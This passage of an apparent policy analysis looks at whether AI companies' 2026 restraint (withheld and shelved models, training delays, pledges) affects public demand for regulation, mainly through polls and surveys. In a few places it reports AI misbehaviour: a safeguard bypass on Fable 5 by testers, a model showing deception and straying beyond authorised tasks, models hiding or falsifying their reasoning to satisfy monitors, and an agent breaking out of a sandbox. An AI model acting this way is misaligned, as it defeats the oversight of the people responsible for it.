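Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards that gave access to its full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

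Two weeks later the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew all the controls after his department reassessed the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

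For two months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, officials discussed rules without imposing any on the company. They blocked Fable 5 three days after its release. This suggests that a failed safeguard on a released model prompts binding action much faster than self-restraint does. But the April announcement may have sped up the June order. Officials had already spent weeks worrying about this kind of model, and might otherwise have paid less attention to Amazon's finding.

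Anthropic had to obey the June order, so the order cannot be used to judge how self-restraint affects public demand for regulation. It is less clear whether OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was voluntary. According to Lawfare's analysis, OpenAI agreed to limits that the government requested, but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse after just seeing a rival lose two products.

Anthropic objected more to how the government had acted than to the power it had used. The company said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a fair process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A company that has experienced improvised government control may prefer a law because it would at least know the rules. This motive differs from wanting to burden competitors or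 believing that the technology is dangerous.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the experts

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

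This announcement revealed less than the Mythos one about what the model could do and more about how it behaved. The details were vague. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Baronchelli's comment comes from *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a set of statements that the Science Media Centre, a British press office, collected for journalists on 29 September. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process and asked for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and wanted "clear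 regulation, led by governments and not by AI companies". Baronchelli also backed OpenAI, comparing the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli wanted slower deployment until companies had dealt with such risks, but did not ask for a law.

These statements are weak evidence about public opinion. A press office chooses whom to approach, and the people who reply quickly tend to be those who already have something to say. Barez works on AI governance and would probably have favoured oversight anyway. Barez was also answering set questions, including one on whether governments should consider slowing AI development, which most people hearing the news would not have been asked. Nobody asked the same experts a week earlier, so their comments can't show that OpenAI's decision changed their views.

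They do show that someone can approve of a company's restraint and still want a law. Barez's reason doesn't depend on how dangerous the model was. Outsiders had no way to know how OpenAI had reached its decision, and a company that can stop a release can also go ahead with it. This objection is about who has the authority to decide, which none of the four perceptions that Kim, Macey and Underhill list quite covers. Announcing that a model is too unsafe to release may remind people that the choice was entirely the company's. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same delay twice, once as the company's decision and once as an independent inspector's.

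### Models that stay inside the company

A company may still use a model internally after holding it back from the public. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful models. The article cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. According to the sources, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

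The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the companies' replies support part of the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays in training a recent model.

The spokesperson's point is a reason for the public to take less reassurance from a withheld model. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from AI models that OpenAI had not released. If a company keeps using a model it has withheld, it has removed most of the danger that a customer will misuse the model, but much less of the danger that the model will escape control or help to build a more dangerous successor.

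OpenAI later disclosed a more thorough form of restraint. In September, it had temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models when an AI agent broke out of a sandbox (an isolated training environment). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed its next model before training began, putting off the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. It was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already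 moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a six-week halt to all progress, a year at that speed would bring about 77% more progress than a full year at the old speed (2 × 46/52 = 1.77).

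A delay before training should alarm people less than a shelved model, since there are no test results to report. On the same day, however, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, as VandeHei and Allen reported. The attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. Anyone studying the public response to the delay would have to separate it from the response to that news.

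The delay also followed strong public pressure, as Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. High demand for regulation that month may therefore have helped cause the delay.

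### Restraint with a call for law

Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking for legislation. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and asked governments to require other leading companies to do the same. The next steps were to set common limits among companies in democratic countries and then to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, so even companies that all want to slow down may not be able to arrange it by themselves.

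*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Under this law, the government could block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following this framework.

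House Speaker Mike Johnson treated the accord as a substitute for a law. Restraint presented that way implies that the problem is under control. Amodei says that Anthropic has acted but that this isn't enough, because the company cannot bind its competitors. Someone who accepts his whole argument has reason to support a law, because it implies that a rule is workable and that most of the danger remains.

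Amodei suggests that the law should make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, about a sixth to a quarter as long. A company that waited 90 days alone would fall three months behind its rivals, whereas a law would delay them all. The law Amodei suggests would therefore still require much more than Anthropic's voluntary wait.

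The call for a law may not persuade many people, just as Coca-Cola's pledges did not make the company more persuasive about bottle deposits. The AI companies' position might have more effect on legislators, who can no longer say that the whole industry considers regulation unworkable. People may also hear about the delay and miss the call for a law. A headline saying that a company has paused its next model includes the reassuring half of Amodei's message but omits why he thinks a law is necessary.

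OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They want companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold, and argue that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. As Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

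They did suggest a measure called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower score means a better model. Companies would have to agree on the test text, but a limit based on the score could be as easy to check as Facebook's promise to remove posts within 24 hours. The limit can't be enforced without a number. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

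The memo therefore falls between a request for a law and an offer to replace one. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, which suggests a role for governments. But companies could adopt the memo's principles in an agreement among themselves. If the public took the memo as such an agreement, it might reduce demand for a law even though it commits OpenAI to very little.

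### Whether the announcements are marketing

Some critics think companies announce these decisions to advertise their products, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds like a very good one and a company that delays it looks responsible. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. An industry-wide slowdown benefits the leading company most.

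Later events provided some support for this view. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement of the training delay and closed the day up 15.9%. After Anthropic withheld Mythos from public sale, the White House began working on guidance that would let federal agencies use new Anthropic models, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk two months earlier. Mythos may well have been the company's most effective promotion to the government.

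The rise in the share price matters for Denicolò's argument that restraint is believable because it is expensive. If investors reward a delay, a company that doesn't care about safety might announce one too. But a single day's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks is poor evidence of what investors thought. They may have liked the delay, or they may have been responding to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

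The main reply is that the dangers were real enough to alarm people who had nothing to sell. Mythos found flaws in software that other companies and governments depend on. Six companies testing Fable 5 got past its safeguards, and Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of Fable 5 sales because the government treated the result as a threat to national security. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, defended close work with outside experts in a letter to the company's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They also mentioned a petition for a slower pace that 394 OpenAI employees signed. A letter of complaint from dismissed staff is unlikely to be part of an advertising campaign.

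Both views may be correct, since a company can profit from publicising a real danger. The effect on demand for regulation depends less on the company's motive than on which parts of the announcement people believe. Someone who dismisses the announcement as hype has no reason to change their mind about regulation. Someone who believes in the danger but distrusts the company is alarmed without being reassured, and should want regulation more than before. Karpf came close to this second position when he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

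## What surveys about AI show

No published survey experiment appears to have tested which parts of an AI company's announcement people believe, or whether the announcement changes what they want from government.

The closest study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), measured support for a company's AI project, not support for a law. Participants imagined that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe that its largest AI model had experiences of its own. Some read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. Members of the public who read that there were none were more opposed to the project than those who read nothing, so people do seem to respond to news about an AI company's precautions.

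That leaves two academic studies of what people want and a large number of polls.

### Safety matters more than who writes the rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

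People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but government proposals only 3 points more often than company proposals. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred the government, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting companies regulate themselves. On AI at work, the seven countries together showed no clear preference either way.

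The effects of the features roughly add up, so a safety proposal from companies should beat an innovation proposal from a government by about 9 points. This is the best reason in the AI surveys to expect crowding out. If people care four times as much about the purpose of the rules as about who writes them, a company that convincingly offers safety offers most of what they want.

But the question was about who would develop the regulation and did not mention enforcement. A respondent could accept rules written by companies while assuming that a public authority would enforce them, much as Germany's hate speech law turned the platforms' own promises into legal duties. Because a pledge that nobody enforces offers less than that, the 3-point gap probably understates how much people prefer binding oversight to a promise.

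The preference for government also grew as people worked through the survey. Compared with the first set of questions, it was 4 points stronger in the second set and 3 points stronger in the third, which implies that it was below 1 point at the start. People may not have a firm view about who should write AI rules until they have thought about several examples. If so, a company that makes its promise before there has been much debate might meet less resistance.

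Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for government over companies was nearly 9 points stronger, but its preference for safety over innovation was about 9 points weaker. Legislators and their staff presumably have more in common with the elite group, so they may be harder than ordinary voters to persuade that companies can write their own rules, but easier to persuade that strict rules would slow innovation too much. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

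### Trust in companies and fear of AI

Trust in technology companies did not predict support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted between May and July 2023. They measured trust by asking whether people trusted AI companies, whether the makers of language models put safety before profits, and whether an AI's makers could control every version of it. A lab's decision to withhold a model might well change someone's answer to the question about safety and profits.

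The researchers also found that people whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher were 0.27 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI development, or about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Their support for bans on advanced AI, such as a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans, was 0.11 standard deviations lower.

Both associations shrank when Bullock and colleagues also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was. The figure for a slowdown fell to 0.14, which was still statistically significant, while the association for bans disappeared. Perceived danger was a much stronger predictor. It was associated with an increase in support of 0.49 standard deviations for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans.

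The result for bans has two possible explanations. Trusting a company may make people less afraid of AI and therefore less supportive of a ban, in which case a reassuring pledge could lower support. Or fear of AI may lead people both to distrust the companies that build it and to want a ban, in which case winning their trust would change little. A survey that asks about trust, fear and bans at the same time can't show which explanation is right.

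The two studies conflict less than they seem. Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for perceived risk from the start, and when Bullock and colleagues did so too, the link between trust and bans vanished in the American data. The survey questions also differed. Someone who trusts AI companies can agree that AI requires regulation and still object to slowing it down. In an unplanned analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with more trust in technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules over company rules, though they still leaned slightly towards government. Trust may have more effect on which kind of regulation people want than on whether they want any.

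Withholding a model could raise both trust in the company and fear of the technology, and the American figures also give a rough sense of the combined effect. If the associations were causal, trust would have to rise about three and a half times as much as fear (0.49 ÷ 0.14) to keep support for a slowdown from growing. That would be hard to achieve by announcing that a model is too dangerous to release. But the comparison applies only to people who learn something new about the danger, and the figures date from roughly the first six months after ChatGPT became widely known.

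### Polls and announcements in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly. It was published nine days after the White House accord, but AP-NORC, like Quinnipiac, had finished interviewing before the companies signed.

The table below therefore uses interview dates wherever the pollster gives them. For the spring and summer, it draws on CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, on a Fox News poll that Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, described, on the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and on Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). CBS News asked about AI again in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

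| Date (2026 unless stated) | Poll or event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Navigator Research | 60% want more regulation of AI; 7% put AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress |
| 17 February–20 March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% say the government has done too little to regulate AI |
| 7 April | Event: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview | |
| 13–15 May | CBS News | Two thirds doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately |
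| Published 28 May | Balara (Fox News) | 77% call it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation |
| 10–11 June | AI Policy Institute | 65% prefer required government review of the most capable models, 22% voluntary review |
| 12 June | Event: the government restricts Anthropic's models (not self-restraint) | |
| From 18 June | Verasight | 89% support compulsory independent review before deployment |
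| August | Navigator Research | 11% put AI among the top five priorities |
| September | Navigator Research | 16% put AI among the top five priorities |
| Published 18 September | CBS News | Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it |
| Ended 27 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development; 74% have little or no trust in AI leaders |
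| 24–28 September | Labow (AP-NORC) | 64% say AI is developing too quickly |
| 28 September | Event: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | Event: six companies sign the White House accord | |
| Early October | Navigator Research | 66% want more regulation; 21% put AI among the top five priorities |

Only Navigator's October figures clearly come after the accord, by about a week at most. None of these polls can reflect the Paris Call or Anthropic's delay in training its next model, because both came in November.

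There is even less evidence about the effect of the 2023 pledges. A few weeks after the first White House commitments, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 56% supported a federal agency to do it while 14% did not. The pledges had evidently not satisfied most people, but a single poll can't show whether they had changed anyone's mind.

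### What the trend rules out

Between December 2025 and early October 2026, AI companies withheld one model, shelved another, called publicly for a slowdown and signed an accord. Demand for regulation rose over the same months on both of Navigator's measures, so visible restraint did not satisfy the public or keep AI off the political agenda. If restraint reduced demand at all, other events more than offset the reduction. Malhotra and colleagues' result for ordinary Americans would suggest a reduction of at most 10 points in support for more regulation. With a reduction that large, other events would have had to raise support by 16 points to produce Navigator's 6-point increase. That isn't impossible in such an eventful year, but it seems more likely that restraint had a smaller effect or none.

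The trend also does not show crowding in. The share who called AI a top-five priority rose by only 4 points in the eight months to August, a period that includes the Mythos announcement, and then by 10 points in about two months. If news of a dangerous model that its maker would not sell had alarmed the public as it alarmed officials, more of the rise would probably have come before August. At least 9 of the 14 points came before October, so very probably before OpenAI shelved its model and the companies signed the accord.

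Other explanations fit the late surge better. The July attack on Hugging Face and September's well-publicised resignations both came shortly before it. Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Fortune reported that data centres had become a prominent subject in the midterm campaign. People were also worried about their jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

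The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September, when it was 53%, although the Mythos announcement and the summer's incidents came in between. Demand for regulation was already growing before any of the 2026 announcements. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. People's opinion of AI may have changed little during 2026 while the issue came to seem more urgent.

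Comparing different pollsters' figures on the pace of AI can be misleading. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. These figures are not directly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. As published, the figures fall only after May, which could suggest that the summer's restraint had calmed people down. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%, and the series then appears to fall from February onward. The difference between the questions is large enough to hide the kind of effect a pledge might have, or to make one appear where there was none.

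### Worries that a safety pledge does not cover

A pledge can reduce public demand for regulation only to the extent that it addresses people's worries. When Navigator asked people to pick their two main concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Economic harm, such as job losses, and harm to society, such as fake content and dependence on AI, each drew 35%. In the AP-NORC poll, adults were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

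Someone could believe every promise in the White House accord and still want a law about jobs or fake videos. If safety accounts for half of the harm a person expects from AI, and the companies' promises would remove half of that, the promises would remove only a quarter of the total. In the formula from the theory section, s falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the citizen in that example still supports a general law on AI.

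When polls ask whether people want "more regulation", respondents may have quite different harms in mind. A lab's pledge could lower support for a safety law while support for regulation in general kept rising because of worries about jobs. This matters less for a law that deals only with advanced models, such as the bills pending in Congress in December 2026.

### Questions that almost everyone answers the same way

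In the Verasight survey, 89% of adults supported requiring companies to publish their safety test results, and 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Figures this high have little room to rise, which statisticians call a ceiling effect.

The surveys show no sign of a large loss of support for regulation, which would be visible even if support were near its ceiling. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found 79% support for requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

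Support can weaken without anyone switching sides. In Verasight's survey, the 89% who supported a rule on publishing test results included 55% who supported it strongly and 34% who supported it less strongly. If a pledge moved a fifth of the first group into the second, total support would still be 89%, but 11% of the public would have become less committed. To detect a pledge's effect, pollsters should therefore report strong support separately or ask people to rank AI against other issues. In Navigator's ranking, AI was at 21%, still far behind the cost of living at 61%.

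### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, worded in a way that favored the standards. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal use with the users.

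Questions that ask people to choose between government and company standards are more relevant to self-restraint, because they offer an alternative to public rules. Voters preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%. They also preferred required review to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%, about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. These questions come closer than most to asking whether a voluntary effort is good enough, and most people said it wasn't. They still don't show whether the companies' conduct changed opinion, because nobody knows how the same voters would have answered if Anthropic had released the model.

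Support for a strict rule also depends on the alternative. In the same survey, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with guardrails, support for the same ban fell to 38%. This adds to the suspicion that some of Malhotra and colleagues' respondents who lost interest in a ban would have accepted a milder binding rule.

Questions about who should oversee AI are especially sensitive to the list of answers. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of voters, the technology industry was the most common choice, at 28%, but government was divided into three options that together drew 61%: state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

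Navigator let people name the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, while AI companies got 21%. The question was about experts in general, so the result doesn't establish whether people would trust the accord's auditors, whom the companies hire.

Trust in government is limited too. Two thirds of CBS News respondents doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, and 39% of AP-NORC respondents said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more were more supportive of both a slowdown and bans. Demand for regulation could therefore fall because people trust government less, even if their opinion of the companies hasn't improved. A pollster who saw support drop after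 a pledge would need to rule out this explanation.

People are at least as doubtful about the industry. According to CBS News (2026), 78% of adults thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. In Verasight's survey, 43% said the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. Only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and another 21% had some. In the illustrative calculation earlier, a half-measure by the whole industry changed a typical supporter's mind only if the supporter was more than 80% confident in it. With trust this low, few people are likely to have that much confidence in a promise that companies could break without penalty.

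### Most people have not followed the details

Verasight began interviewing on 18 June, six days after the export-control order against Anthropic. It asked people whom they trusted more to decide whether the company's model was safe. Of those surveyed, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) presents this result as Americans trusting the government twice as much as Anthropic. That is accurate for the people who picked a side, but they were a minority. The dispute involved the federal government and two withdrawn products, so it had probably received at least as much attention as most safety pledges do. Even fewer people are likely to know what a typical pledge contains.

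Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether respondents could identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. Only 23% got all three right. Someone who has never heard of Anthropic can't be reassured or alarmed by its decision to hold back a model.

Any announcement has a small average effect on public opinion because many people never hear about it. If 44% of the public had followed a story and it lowered their support for a law by 5 points, average support would fall by about 2 points, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not distinguish from chance. To estimate how AI pledges affect overall public opinion, even a well-run survey experiment would therefore need a separate estimate of how many people normally hear about them.

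Many survey answers about AI regulation are first impressions. People who say that companies should meet independent standards may not know that some companies have agreed to hire auditors, or that California already requires published safety frameworks. Their views could shift in either direction as the subject becomes more familiar. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who answered all three knowledge questions correctly preferred government rules over company rules more strongly than the rest did. This hints that learning more about AI may not make people more willing to rely on the companies, though better-informed people also differ in education and other ways.

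Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in a July 2026 national survey of 5,154 American adults, using AI appeared to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. As more people use AI every day, fewer may tell pollsters that they have no opinion, even if they know no more about what AI companies have promised.
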